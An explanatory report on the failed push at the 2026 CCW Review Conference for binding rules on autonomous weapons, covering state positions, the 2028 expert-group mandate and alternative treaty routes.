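The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. According to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, the three countries regarded the demands as premature and excessive.

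CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the result should take, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Article 36 had written in 2025 that Russia, the United States or others would quite likely block negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument, which is roughly what happened.

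Support elsewhere in the UN is much wider. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and in November, more than 95 spoke for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots. The resolution is not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations in New York without pressing for them in Geneva.

The supporters have another way forward. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a state can propose a new protocol in writing and a majority of the members, 65 of the 128, can call a conference to negotiate it. By September, 70 members supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, although some might not want to go ahead over the objections of the major powers. Panama suggested exploring this route, while South Africa, which also wants negotiations,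 warned against moving the work outside the convention.

Other groups of states have made weapons treaties without the largest military powers. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines nor the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The mine treaty still led many countries to destroy their stocks, but several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, particularly from states that expect their radio links to be jammed in a war.
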